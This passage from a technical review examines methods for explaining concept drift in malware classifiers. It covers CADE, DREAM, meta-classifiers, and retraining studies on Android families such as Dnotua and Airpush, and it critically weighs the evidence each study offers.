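Counterfactuals can also describe a change in the deployed classifier. Here they show the smallest change to an input that would make the classifier give a different answer. In *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, Ignacy Stępka and Jerzy Stefanowski calculate them for whole groups of samples, using the old classifier before a drift and the retrained one after it.

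Their program finds a counterfactual for every sample and records the change as an arrow from the sample to its counterfactual. It then repeatedly merges groups that lie close together and have arrows in similar directions. Each final group has a centre and one average arrow. The program matches every old group with the nearest new one and compares their arrows.

This is the analysis that resolved the case of the exchanged labels. The centres of the affected groups swapped classes and the arrows reversed.

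In another artificial example, one group of points vanished. The old and retrained classifiers gave almost identical answers, but the arrows of the remaining groups changed moderately. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the classifier's underlying logic had shifted, but the missing data could also explain the change. Their program looks for counterfactuals where there are many data points, so arrows that used to lead to the vanished group must point elsewhere even if the classifier stays the same. Applying the old classifier to the new data would show how much of the change comes from the data alone.

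All three of their examples use artificial data with two features and separate clusters. They expect the method to work less well on data without clear groups. They also had to replace the original procedure for finding counterfactuals because its results varied too much between random starts.

### CADE and the distance to known classes

The methods so far need a reasonable number of new samples. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) detects and explains drifting samples one at a time. (This is not the team behind DriftVis.) Its main target is a sample from a new class, such as a malware family absent from the training data.

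CADE first trains an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses an app's features into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the features from them. An ordinary autoencoder minimises only the reconstruction error. CADE adds a contrastive loss, which depends on the distance d between two compressed samples:

- same class: d²
- different classes: (m − d)² if d is below the margin m, otherwise 0

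With a margin of 10, two apps from different families add 36 to the loss at a distance of 4 and nothing at a distance of 12. Training therefore pulls each family into a tight group and pushes the groups apart.

Next, CADE calculates the centre of each class and the median distance of its training samples from that centre. For a new sample, it takes the difference between the sample's distance and this median, then divides it by the class's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. If the result exceeds 3.5 for every class, the sample counts as drifting. For example, if the median distance is 1 and the deviation is 0.2, a sample at distance 3 scores (3 − 1) / 0.2 = 10. In a class with the same median but a deviation of 1, it would score only 2, so it would not count as drifting.

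CADE explains a drifting app by finding a small set of features that separate it from the nearest class. It replaces the app's values for these features with those of the training app closest to the class's centre, and searches for the set that brings the drifting app as close as possible to that centre.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families in the Drebin dataset. They withheld one family at a time from training and measured how well CADE distinguished that family's apps from later apps in the other seven. Its average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier detector, and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. CADE also scored 0.96 on network traffic with three kinds of attack.

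Some of the alarms counted as false were caused by real drift within known families. When the researchers withheld the FakeInstaller family from training, CADE also flagged apps from the known families GingerMaster and Plankton, whose later variants looked very different from the few available for training. Similarly, on Windows malware from a security company, CADE's F1 fell to 0.87 with 15 known families because some of their variants had drifted further than the new families.

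To test the explanations, the researchers used FakeDoc as the new family. CADE selected 44.7 of 1,340 features on average. Replacing them reduced the distance to the nearest centre from 5.363 to 0.065, and 97.64% of the apps no longer counted as drifting. Replacing the same number of random features had almost no effect on the distance. For network traffic, replacing the features CADE selected reduced the distance from 11.715 to 2.349, but only 1.41% of the samples no longer counted as drifting.

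The shorter distance shows that the search does what it was designed to do, but not that the features mean anything to an analyst. To check that, the researchers examined one randomly chosen FakeDoc app, whose nearest family was GingerMaster. Many of the selected features concerned text messages, which fits published reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid text-message services. This match is encouraging, although the researchers judged it themselves after seeing the list. The list also included Bluetooth and Wi-Fi permissions, which their account of FakeDoc does not explain.

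The features that make an app new may also differ from those that make a detector miss it. A detector trained to separate malware from goodware would probably treat FakeDoc's text-message permissions as suspicious, which would help it catch FakeDoc. The main Android test contained no goodware, so it shows that CADE can find a new family among other malicious apps, but it doesn't show whether CADE can do so among the much larger number of benign apps that a real detector receives. Chow and colleagues study the decline of detectors that separate malware from goodware.

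A smaller experiment did include goodware. The researchers trained a malware detector on Drebin and applied it to another dataset, Marvin, with 9,592 benign and 9,179 malicious apps, where its F1 was 0.70. After they added 100 Marvin apps chosen by CADE to the training data, F1 rose to 0.91, compared with 0.71 for 100 apps chosen by Transcend. They did not report a result for 100 random apps, which would have shown how much of the gain came from CADE's choice. About half of the Marvin apps were malicious, compared with about a tenth in the TESSERACT dataset. The experiment tested CADE's selection of apps and did not test its explanations.

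### DREAM and malware behaviours

He et al. object that CADE ignores the deployed classifier. They tested several detectors on 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps, counting a sample as drifting if the classifier got it wrong. CADE's average AUC was 0.645, about the same as the 0.647 they got from the classifier's own confidence. By 2020 CADE's AUC had fallen to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. CADE was not designed to predict a particular classifier's errors, but the result confirms that unusual apps and misclassified apps can be quite different groups.

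The DREAM system keeps the autoencoder but makes some of the compressed numbers each stand for a malicious behaviour, such as stealing information, remote control or secretly downloading files. It learns these numbers from behaviour labels, which come from technical reports or from running the programs, and skips labels that are missing. The other numbers can represent whatever else separates the families.

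DREAM then reconstructs each new app from these numbers and gives both versions to the deployed classifier. The drift score rises if the classifier has low confidence on the original or classifies the reconstruction differently. DREAM explains a drifting app by searching for replacements, as CADE does, but it replaces behaviours instead of raw features. An analyst might learn that remote control distinguishes the app from the family the classifier assigned it to, which is easier to understand than a list of 45 permissions and function calls.

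Analysts can correct the family label and the behaviours, and DREAM uses these corrections to update the classifier. With 10 newly labelled samples, F1 was 168.4% higher than after ordinary retraining, and with 100 samples it was 6.0% higher. These gains come from the whole update procedure, so they are only indirect evidence that the behaviour explanations are correct. He et al. acknowledge that the explanations may be inaccurate for drifting samples, because the behaviours evolve. A new behaviour would also have no number of its own until someone added it to the list.

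### Meta-classifiers for the class and the boundary

Tripathi and colleagues use separate models to find out whether malware or goodware itself changed, or whether the boundary between them was badly placed. Their pipeline has three levels of alarm. The first monitors the main classifier's overall error rate, and the second its errors on malware and goodware separately.

The third level uses two additional models, called meta-classifiers. One learns to distinguish the malware that the main classifier recognised after training from the malware it missed, and the other does the same for goodware. If new malware stops resembling the recognised kind, the malware model's alarm goes off even if the main classifier still gets the right answers. The combination of alarms determines the diagnosis:

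| Alarms | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Overall errors, errors in a class and changed class | The class changed and this is causing errors |
| Overall errors and errors in a class | The boundary was badly placed |
| Overall errors only | False alarm |
| Changed class only | Early change, not yet causing errors |

For an early change, the pipeline also checks the main classifier's confidence. If average confidence falls from 80% to 60%, the new samples are approaching the decision boundary and it may be time to retrain. If confidence stays at 80%, the samples are moving parallel to the boundary.

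The researchers ran the pipeline more than 5,000 times with different drift detectors, settings and proportions of malware, and repeated the experiments on the larger AndroZoo dataset. They report that it explained every drift alarm and never produced an "impossible" combination. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their full table assigns a diagnosis to all eight combinations of the three alarms, which guaranteed an explanation for every alarm. The impossible cases concern only the direction of a change, such as samples crossing the boundary without an overall alarm.

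Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed a possible cause. When they discarded more of the goodware, leaving less data to learn from, the pipeline reported badly placed boundaries more often. When they made the drift detectors less sensitive, it reported fewer false alarms, and boundary problems didn't increase. One would expect both results if the diagnoses were right.

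Retraining after class-change alarms gave the best average F1 but meant retraining more often. In a timed run on Drebin, the class-change policy retrained 13 times, compared with 5 for the ordinary policy, and took nearly nine times as long.

The pipeline treats all malware as one class, which limits the diagnosis. In the two-family example, family B spreads although neither family's code changes. Because the main classifier misses most of family B, the malware model would probably flag malware as changed. Tripathi and colleagues suggest learning several malware concepts instead of one. The pipeline also doesn't identify the features responsible for the drift.

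### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it explains | Labels needed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date model | A population | Dates; class labels optional | Planted changes, simulated sensor faults |
| Counterfactuals from the other period | Typical samples of a population | Dates; class labels optional | Known changes in digits and photographs |
| Group counterfactuals | Groups within a population | Classes of old and new samples | Three artificial datasets |
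| CADE | One sample | Classes of training samples | Shorter distances, case studies |
| DREAM | One sample | Classes and behaviours of training samples | Performance of the updated classifier |
| Meta-classifiers | A whole class | Classes of old and new samples | Effects of changing the data and settings |

Labels are available after the fact, so for drift forensics it matters more whether a method explains one sample or many. A fall in recall involves many apps, so explaining a single app is only a start. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest clustering drifting samples and inspecting a few from each cluster. An analyst could then count how many of the classifier's misses belong to each cluster, which would connect CADE's explanations to the loss of performance.

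Planted changes are the strictest check because the right answer is known, but most of them were much simpler than the way real malware evolves. The FakeDoc case involves real malware, but the only check available is against published reports on how the family behaves. Those reports can confirm that text messages are central to FakeDoc, but not that text messages caused a particular classifier to fail.

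## Retraining experiments on malware classifiers

Retraining is a more direct test of whether a particular change made a classifier fail. The analyst changes the training data in one respect and checks whether the errors disappear. Chow and colleagues built their 2023 study of Android malware around such experiments.

### The base classifier and the oracles

The researchers used the Transcendent dataset, which extends the TESSERACT data to the end of 2018. They sent every app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file, and used AVClass2 to turn the results into malware family names. This produced 177 families, and they kept the five largest. Airpush, Dowgin, Kuguo and Revmob are adware, which shows people advertisements they didn't ask for. Dnotua is riskware, which may steal network information, ask for full control of the phone or install other malicious apps.

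The base classifier is a linear support vector machine that uses Drebin's yes/no features and was trained on data from the first six months of 2014. The researchers number the test months from 1, so month 1 should be July 2014 and month 54 December 2018.

For each test month, they also trained two oracles. They split the month's apps in half and tested all three classifiers on one half. The first oracle trained on the original six months plus the other half of the test month. The second trained on the same data without the test month's goodware, so its only recent apps were malicious.

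The first oracle's lead over the base classifier may overstate how much of the loss was avoidable. Malware writers often release many nearly identical apps, and splitting the month's apps into training and test halves can put copies in both, so part of the lead may come from recognising copies.

### Points of interest

It would take too long to study all the months closely, so Chow and colleagues use a formula to pick a few:

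d(t) = F1 of the first oracle in month t − F1 of the base classifier in month t

jump(t) = d(t) − d(t−1)

Among the months in which the oracle is ahead, they choose the three with the largest jumps and call them points of interest. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Month | Oracle | Base | Gap d | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | – |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
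| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | −0.02 |

If the analyst wants two months, the formula picks months 5 and 3. The gap in month 6 is almost as large as in month 5, but it had already opened by then. The formula therefore finds the months in which a problem starts, provided it starts suddenly. It can miss a gap that widens by 0.02 a month, which reaches 0.48 after two years without a large jump.

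In the real data, the formula picked months 25, 31 and 52, which should be July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018. The jump in month 31 depends on the gap in month 30 (December 2016), and Chow and colleagues later noted in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that the dataset has only 75 samples for that month. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but a real change in January 2017 is still likely because Dnotua first appears in the dataset then.

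### Counting the missed apps in each family

The next step is to find out which families the oracle catches and the base classifier misses. For each family and month, the researchers calculate

m = max(0, (apps caught by the oracle − apps caught by the base classifier) / N)

where N is the total number of apps in the month. Suppose there are 1,000 test apps, including these three families:

| Family | Apps | Caught by base | Caught by oracle | m |
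|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0.03 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 22 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The measure correctly singles out family A. It does not flag family C, although the base classifier misses 27 of the family's 30 apps, because the oracle misses just as many. The measure counts only errors that fresh data would fix. It also hides any family, such as B, on which the oracle does worse than the base classifier.

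Airpush was the only family with a clear score in month 25. In months 31 and 52, both Dnotua and Airpush had one. Dnotua is an emerging family because the training data contain none of its apps. The training data do include Airpush apps, so if the classifier misses later ones, the family may have evolved.

### The small effect of goodware

Chow and colleagues compared the two oracles to see whether changes in goodware also hurt the classifier's performance. The oracles' F1 scores were nearly the same, so training on recent goodware in addition to recent malware did little to improve the classifier. The researchers conclude that goodware hardly drifted.

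Data from a longer period fit this conclusion. *LAMDA* reports error rates for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, after training on apps from 2013 and 2014:

| Test period | Malware missed | Goodware wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer while misses rose sharply, so the losses came almost entirely from missed malware. Goodware may also have changed, because it can change a lot without looking more like malware.

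### Adding Dnotua to the training data

In their main test of the diagnosis, Chow and colleagues trained a new classifier on the original six months of data plus Dnotua apps from months 31 to 36. They report that detection improved significantly, though some drops in F1 remained, which they attribute partly to Airpush. They show the result as a curve without an average, so it's hard to say what share of the lost performance the Dnotua samples recovered.

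The curve covers every month, including the six that supplied the new training samples. The researchers explain how they kept training and test apps apart for the oracles, but they describe no such precaution here. If the classifier was tested on apps it had trained on, its success in months 31 to 36 means little, and only the later months count as evidence.

The experiment also lacks a control. The added apps belonged to Dnotua, but they were also about three years newer than the rest of the training data, so recent malware from any family might have helped. The researchers could have added the same number of Airpush apps from the same months, or a random mix of malware, and compared the results. They could also have reported recall for each family before and after retraining, since training on Dnotua may change how well the classifier detects other families.

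A fuller version of the experiment would add later samples of each family alone and in every combination. With five families, this means training 32 classifiers for each choice of months, which is feasible for a linear model. The analyst could then calculate each family's share of the loss as a Shapley value.

### Classifiers trained on one family

Some of the missing evidence comes from another experiment. Chow and colleagues trained five classifiers, each on goodware and the malware of a single family. For four families they used the first six months of the dataset. Dnotua had no apps that early, so they used months 31 to 37. They then tested each classifier on the remaining months. The table gives the share of each family's apps that it caught:

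| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84.00% | 1.12% | 93.70% | 0.97% | 1.99% |
| Dnotua | 54.13% | 98.72% | 41.06% | 16.55% | 1.99% |
| Kuguo | 61.24% | 1.17% | 36.78% | 18.99% | 7.14% |
| Airpush | 2.92% | 0.16% | 2.96% | 51.41% | 3.04% |
| Revmob | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.30% | 100.00% |

The Dnotua column is better evidence for the diagnosis than the retraining curve. None of the classifiers trained on the other four families caught more than 1.17% of Dnotua apps, while the one trained on early Dnotua apps caught nearly all the later ones. The base classifier therefore probably missed Dnotua because it had no examples, and a few months of examples would have fixed this.

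The researchers also use the table to judge which families evolved. If a family's code stays the same, a classifier trained on its early apps should recognise the later ones. By this test, Airpush and Kuguo evolved, while Revmob and Dnotua hardly changed. The comparison slightly favours Dnotua, because its classifier had to stay accurate for at most 17 months, compared with 54 for the others.

The conclusion that Kuguo evolved is doubtful. The classifier trained on Kuguo caught only 36.78% of later Kuguo apps, but the one trained on equally old Dowgin data caught 93.70%. Later Kuguo apps must therefore still have looked much like malware from early 2014. The Kuguo classifier may have had too few examples, or examples that were too similar. Chow and colleagues notice that detecting Kuguo depends heavily on Dowgin, but still attribute the low figure to evolution.

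Recall on held-out apps from the training months would help settle this. If the Kuguo classifier also caught only about 37% of those, its recall would not have declined. The same check would be useful for Airpush, although evolution is more plausible there because no classifier trained on another family caught even a fifth of the Airpush apps.

The researchers' other evidence on evolution is mixed. Their t-SNE map suggested that Dnotua had changed more than Dowgin, but the recall figures suggest the opposite. They also listed the five most important features for each family in several months. Four of Airpush's top five features in month 1 were missing from its month 52 list, which included market.android.com and an address belonging to Airpush itself.

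For Revmob, the addresses revmob.com and android.revmob.com stayed at the top. The researchers attribute the perfect recall to every Revmob app containing this address, but they also report that the two addresses appear in only 11.27% and 11.19% of Revmob samples, which contradicts this. The percentages may refer to some other group of apps, but if they are right, the addresses can't explain why the classifier caught every Revmob app.

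### The families left out

Chow and colleagues kept five of 177 families to simplify the analysis. Before continuing, they checked that performance declined similarly on the reduced and full datasets. This is reassuring, but similar declines can have different causes. The classifier may have missed many of the other 172 families for other reasons, which an analysis of five families can't detect. The finding that two families drove most of the decline has therefore been shown only for the reduced dataset.

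The researchers acknowledge that their choice ignores trends in smaller families, and they call for better ways to select families. Small families matter even more in later data. *LAMDA* counts singletons, malicious apps that share a family with no other app in the dataset. They made up 5% of its malware in 2014, 52% in 2018 and 84% in 2021. Even an analysis of every family with more than one member in 2021 would have covered less than a sixth of that year's malware.

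Studies still commonly use only a few malware families. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses KronoDroid, an Android dataset with 240 families, and also keeps only the five largest. The stated reason is that the study needs enough samples over long periods. This need is hard to avoid when the method follows families month by month.

Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on accurate family labels, representative samples and a simple classifier. They expect it to work in other fields but tried it on only one dataset. They leave open whether the drift came from real changes in malware behaviour, a crude description of the apps, or both.

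Although they write about root causes, they identify a family and some features, not the event that caused the drift. Antivirus companies may have begun to flag a kind of app they used to tolerate, for example. Or Dnotua's sudden rise may be partly an artefact of how the data was collected, since Chow and colleagues later found that the mix of families in such a dataset depends on when researchers draw the sample.

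### The features that gained weight

The oracle recognised Dnotua and Airpush apps that the base classifier missed, so Chow and colleagues compared the features that the two classifiers relied on for these apps. They give the average "weight" of the top three features for each family, and how common each feature is:

| Family | Feature | Base | Oracle | Share of goodware | Share of family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
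| Dnotua | googletagmanager.com | 0.692 | 41.650 | 39.21% | 88.60% |
| Dnotua | startService | 0.613 | 33.972 | 6.09% | 87.96% |
| Dnotua | Icon in the app menu | 13.307 | 3.612 | 99.44% | 100.00% |
| Airpush | market.android.com | 0.956 | 86.399 | 0.74% | 51.51% |
| Airpush | googletagmanager.com | 0.785 | 21.608 | 39.21% | 64.32% |
| Airpush | play.google.com | 12.840 | 14.161 | 0.89% | 72.74% |

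A linear classifier has only one weight per feature, yet the base values for googletagmanager.com differ between the two families. The numbers are therefore probably average attributions, which depend on both the weight and how many of the missed apps have the feature.

Neither of the main Dnotua features is malicious. Google Tag Manager is a legitimate tool for tracking and advertising, and its address is slightly more common in goodware (39.21%) than in malware as a whole (37.15%). The command startService starts a part of the app that runs in the background, which malware often does, as do many ordinary apps.

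The two features are more useful together. If they occur independently, about 2.4% of goodware has both, compared with 78% of Dnotua. A linear classifier can exploit this by weighting the features so that neither triggers an alarm alone but both together do.

When one of these values increases, the paper prints the new value as a percentage of the old one. The rise of play.google.com from 12.84 to 14.161 appears as 110%, although it is only 10%. The base classifier already relied on this feature and still missed the apps, so the feature does little to explain the oracle's success. The error doesn't affect the argument about the other features, such as googletagmanager.com in Dnotua, whose value rose about sixtyfold.

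The most informative feature for Airpush is the address market.android.com, and 97.37% of all samples that contain it belong to Airpush. About 17.5% of the Airpush apps with this address date from month 25, one of sixty months. This suggests that a burst of similar apps arrived that month, perhaps from one advertising campaign or one batch in the collection, because gradual evolution would have spread the apps more evenly.

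### New features or new data

Malware changes partly by using things that no earlier program used, such as a new code library or a new web address. A classifier trained earlier has no feature for these. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the decline comes from this. They distinguish two kinds of drift:

- In data-space drift, the set of features F stays the same, and the distribution of the data over those features changes.
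- In feature-space drift, new samples bring new features, so that F itself becomes a different set F′.

For example, a ransomware detector might have two features, how often a program writes to disk and how complex its code is. If new ransomware writes to disk ten times as often, that is data-space drift. If it starts to use a new encryption library, an engineer could add a third feature for the library, and that would be feature-space drift.

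They collected about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a period of 84 months. Most of the apps came from AndroZoo, a large research archive. They then compared three ways of running a neural network on Drebin features:

| Setting | Training data | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First three months only | 20,000 chosen in the first three months |
| Fixed features | Latest three months, every month | The same 20,000 throughout |
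| Updated features | Latest three months, every month | A new choice of 20,000 each month |

The baseline's F1 fell over time, while both retrained classifiers kept a high and almost identical F1. In later years the classifier with fixed features was slightly better, possibly because monthly updates pick up features that are useful only for a short time. The result was the same with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two kinds of support vector machine.

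This happened even though apps kept changing. The number of distinct features grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. By then, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app, but these were apparently enough.

#### Whether old features stood in for new ones

One possible explanation is that the new features were duplicates of old ones. If every app with a new advertising library also asks for one particular older permission, a classifier can use that permission instead. Chen and colleagues checked this on the last three months of data and found an average correlation of 0.0024 between the 19,356 newly chosen features and the 1,495 old ones that were still in use but no longer selected. They took this as evidence against the explanation.

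The average correlation can't rule out that the new features duplicate old ones, because it covers nearly 29 million pairs. If each new feature were perfectly correlated with one of the 1,495 old features and uncorrelated with the rest, the average would be 1/1,495, or about 0.0007, which is even lower than the value the researchers found. For each new feature, they would need to report its highest correlation with an old one, or how well a combination of old features predicts it.

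If old features can substitute for new ones, the experiment shows that a detector doesn't need the new features, but a new library might still have caused the change in the malware. The design also retrains on new data before updating the features, so any loss that either step could have repaired counts as data-space drift. The same problem of order arises when two changes both contribute to a drop in performance.

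The researchers also found that the new features had an average weight of 0.0104 in the updated classifier, compared with 0.0008 for the old features they replaced. The classifier therefore relied heavily on features that didn't improve its results. An analyst who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the new features were essential.

#### Windows programs and noisy labels

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, using 800,000 malicious and 700,000 benign files. Without retraining, F1 fell by 17% at the start of 2018, where EMBER's creators had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect. Retraining recovered most of the loss, whether the features were fixed or updated.

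Only some EMBER features can be new, mainly the names of functions that a program imports or exports. The number of distinct names and similar strings rose from 4.4 million in the first three months to 20.7 million. The researchers also trained classifiers on the strings alone, in case other features, such as file size, were hiding an effect. These classifiers performed slightly worse, but updating the features still made almost no difference. EMBER compresses the strings into a fixed-length list of numbers, which the researchers suggest may make the classifier less sensitive to new strings.

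The researchers found one exception, DroidEvolver, where adding new features helped. This system updates itself after each new app and uses its own predictions as labels, so its mistakes enter its training data. In a test on 24 months of Android apps, its F1 was between about 0.6 and 0.7 with these labels. When the researchers supplied true labels, F1 rose above 0.8 and new features again made almost no difference. They don't explain the exception but recommend more research on it. The exception matters less for drift forensics because the analyst has better labels, though even those come from antivirus programs and contain errors.

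#### Evidence in favour of new features

*Fast & Furious* (2022), by contrast, concludes that updating the vocabulary is necessary. The vocabulary is the list of words, such as permissions and function names, that serve as the classifier's features. The paper describes an Android malware pipeline that responds to each drift alarm by either updating the classifier or rebuilding both the classifier and its vocabulary. On a subset of AndroZoo with 284,268 apps, rebuilding raised the F1 of a random forest from 65.86% to 75.05% with one drift detector.

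The full results are more mixed. The paper tested 16 combinations of two datasets, two classifiers and four drift detectors. Rebuilding raised F1 in ten and lowered it in six. The largest drop was about five percentage points.

A rebuilt classifier has a new vocabulary, but it also starts from scratch with recent data, while an updated one keeps what it learned from older apps. Some of the gains from rebuilding may therefore come from forgetting the older apps. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same training window in both retrained settings.

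Vocabulary size may explain the rest of the disagreement. *Fast & Furious* keeps only 100 words for each type of information, at most about 1,000 features in total, whereas Chen and colleagues never tested fewer than 10,000. A small vocabulary is more likely to run out of useful features as apps change. The finding that new features hardly matter should therefore apply only to classifiers that start with a large vocabulary.

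### Whether the two 2023 studies agree

Chow and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a new family, Dnotua, while Chen and colleagues find that new features hardly matter. Both can be true, because a new family doesn't have to introduce new features. The base classifier already gave some weight to googletagmanager.com and startService, so both must have occurred in the first six months of data. The classifier could have recognised Dnotua with features it already had, and it only needed examples of the family to learn the right weights.

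Suppose Dnotua is the only malware, and a month has 5,000 benign apps and 300 Dnotua apps. At the rates in the table, about 305 of the benign apps and 264 of the Dnotua apps use startService. Before Dnotua arrived, every app with this feature was benign, but now about 46% are malicious. For a classifier that uses only this feature, this change is conditional shift. Chen and colleagues would call it data-space drift.

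The studies are therefore compatible, and the Dnotua case shows how data-space drift can do so much damage. However, the two studies are not independent, because three researchers worked on both and both use Drebin features.

New features may still have contributed to the improvement in detection. The top features for the classifier trained on Dnotua also include a screen called "Mustach", which looks specific to this family, and the paper doesn't report whether any app from the first six months had it. A further experiment could add the Dnotua samples again but allow the classifier only features from those six months. If detection improved just as much, new features would not have contributed.

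*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) gives some indirect support to the emphasis on existing features. It follows several retraining strategies on EMBER and an Android dataset, and compares their F1 curves with a measure of how stable the relation between features and classes is over time. Strategies that preserved this relation better also tended to have higher F1. But this support rests on two sets of curves looking alike, and a good classifier could produce both patterns.

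### Later evidence about Dnotua and Airpush

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment in 2025 or 2026, but several studies include the same families. *TIF* (2025), which develops a detector meant to stay accurate for longer, reports that Dowgin gradually disappeared from its data as new families emerged, and that Airpush's features shifted although it was present throughout. Both observations fit the account of Chow and colleagues.

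*LAMDA* suggests the opposite. It compares features from one year to the next within each of ten families that occur in every year it covers from 2013 to 2024. Airpush was fairly stable, while Dnotua fluctuated, with a spike around 2017–2018 that the paper interprets as instability. However, the paper describes its score as a similarity, so an upward spike would mean that Dnotua's apps had become more alike, which would fit the 98.72% recall very well.

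*LAMDA* reports a second measurement that doesn't have this problem. The researchers trained a CADE model on apps from 2013 and measured how far later apps lay from the known families. Dnotua was among the families whose drifting apps were most clearly separated from the rest, so at least some later Dnotua apps differed strongly from those of 2013.

Both results can be true, because the wave of Dnotua apps that began in 2017 may have been uniform but quite different from the few earlier ones. Dnotua was rare in McNdroid's counts for 2016 and common in those for 2017, which supports this explanation. Chow and colleagues classed Dnotua as an emerging family because their training data contained no early Dnotua apps. With LAMDA's data, they would have had to class it as an evolving family.

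Given the early apps, the base classifier may have failed either because malware changed or because its training data were too limited. Tripathi and colleagues make this distinction between a changed class and a badly placed boundary. A larger sample from early 2014 might have included a few Dnotua apps, but they would probably not have helped much if the later wave was very different.

How much a malware family appears to drift can also depend on how researchers describe its apps. Kamol and colleagues measured drift within families using program files, sandbox behaviour and call graphs. The files of families such as Root, Mecor and Fusob changed a lot. Sandbox behaviour and call graphs showed less drift than files for some families and more for others. Drebin uses only files, so the low recall on later Airpush apps doesn't show whether Airpush also began to behave differently on the phone.

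## Forensic analysis of Windows executables

Many detectors for Windows malware, like Drebin on Android, examine program files without running them. An analyst can measure exactly how old and new files differ, but it is harder to tell whether a difference means that the malware does something new or only that its developers built or wrapped the same program differently.

### What a program file contains

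Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers, which hold the information Windows needs to load the program, such as the type of processor and the location of the first instruction. The headers also include a timestamp, which normally records when a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, built the file. The sections follow the headers. One usually contains the machine code, and others contain data, icons or text. The file also lists its imports, which are the functions the program uses from Windows libraries, for example to open a file or contact a server.

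A disassembler translates the machine code into readable instructions. Researchers often keep only each instruction's name and discard the values it works on. The sequence "push, mov, call, mov" then contains three adjacent pairs, or 2-grams: push–mov, mov–call and call–mov. A control-flow graph describes the code's structure. Each node is a block of instructions that always run in a row, and an arrow leads from one block to another if the program can run the second right after the first. A yes/no decision appears as a block with two outgoing arrows.

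Reading an executable without running it is fast and safe. *Navigating Concept Drift and Packing Complexity in Malware Family Classification* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2024) compares this approach with two alternatives. Running malware in a sandbox takes longer, and some malware detects the sandbox and changes its behaviour. Copying a computer's memory for analysis can take two minutes per sample and produce more than a gigabyte of data.

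Packing is the main obstacle to reading a file. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short piece of code that restores it when the file runs. A disassembler then shows little more than this unpacking code, followed by data that look random. Entropy measures how random the data look. It is highest, at 8 bits per byte, when all 256 byte values are equally common, and it is lower for ordinary machine code.

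Investigators prefer a cause stated in terms of imports or instructions because they can check it. If an explanation of drift names an imported function, they can open an old file and a new one, see whether only the new one imports the function, and find the code that calls it. They may also have to justify their decisions to others, and a neural network's score alone is of little use for that.

### Early work on drift within families

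In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) asked whether malware families drift. They knew of no earlier work that had tracked such drift. An antivirus company gave them more than 3,500 unpacked samples from the Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient families, with header timestamps from 2003 to 2009.

One family contained 188,469 different instruction pairs, too many to follow individually. The researchers instead picked a random early sample and calculated its cosine similarity to each later one. If a family evolves gradually, the similarity should fall. They tested this on a series of versions of Agobot, a malware kit. Other researchers had made the series by switching on one more function in each version, and the similarity fell as expected.

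In the three real families, similarity didn't fall. The similarities for instruction pairs formed flat, parallel bands throughout the period, so each family seemed to contain several kinds of code that hardly changed.

Pairs of bytes gave a different result for Agent, where the similarity jumped between about 0.73 and 0.98. The timestamps explained the jumps. At the lower level, 795 samples had exactly the same timestamp, to the second, and another 248 shared a different one. At the higher level, 505 samples shared a third timestamp. The researchers concluded that each batch was a single program packed in many different ways, which the unpacking tool had restored with small differences. An analyst who looked only at the bytes would have reported a sudden drift.

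These three batches make up about four fifths of the Agent samples, and their timestamps all fall within ten days of December 2008. The flat bands are therefore weak evidence about how Agent changed over seven years.

Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia also trained classifiers on an older and a newer set of samples and tested both on the same files. A support vector machine that separated malware from benign files was 99.87% accurate when trained on the older set and 99.95% accurate when trained on the newer one. Most other results were similarly close. All the benign files were system libraries from Windows XP, which probably made the task easy. The researchers warn against applying their result to malware in general.

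Their division of the possible causes has lasted better than the measurements, and the 2026 study of decision-tree rules described below still uses it:

- Natural evolution: the authors add functions, correct errors or adapt the program to a new system.
- Environmental evolution: a new compiler, new compiler settings or new libraries change the file, although the malicious source code is the same.
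- Polymorphic evolution: automatic tools, mostly packers, change how the file looks but not what it does.

### Three steps from failure to cause

*Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* turns from the families to the classifier's failures. The study uses three steps:

1. It trains models on rolling windows, which means that the training period moves forward in time, and compares how much drift each model suffers.
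2. It varies how much history the training data cover.
3. It analyses the misclassified samples and the features, to find what caused the drift.

The first two steps can separate the effect of the training data's age from the effect of its amount. Suppose the test month is December. A model trained on January to March and one trained on September to November each use three months of data, so a difference in their performance probably comes from age. A third model, trained on January to November, uses the same recent data as the second plus eight older months. If it does no better than the second, the second model's errors were not due to a lack of older examples.

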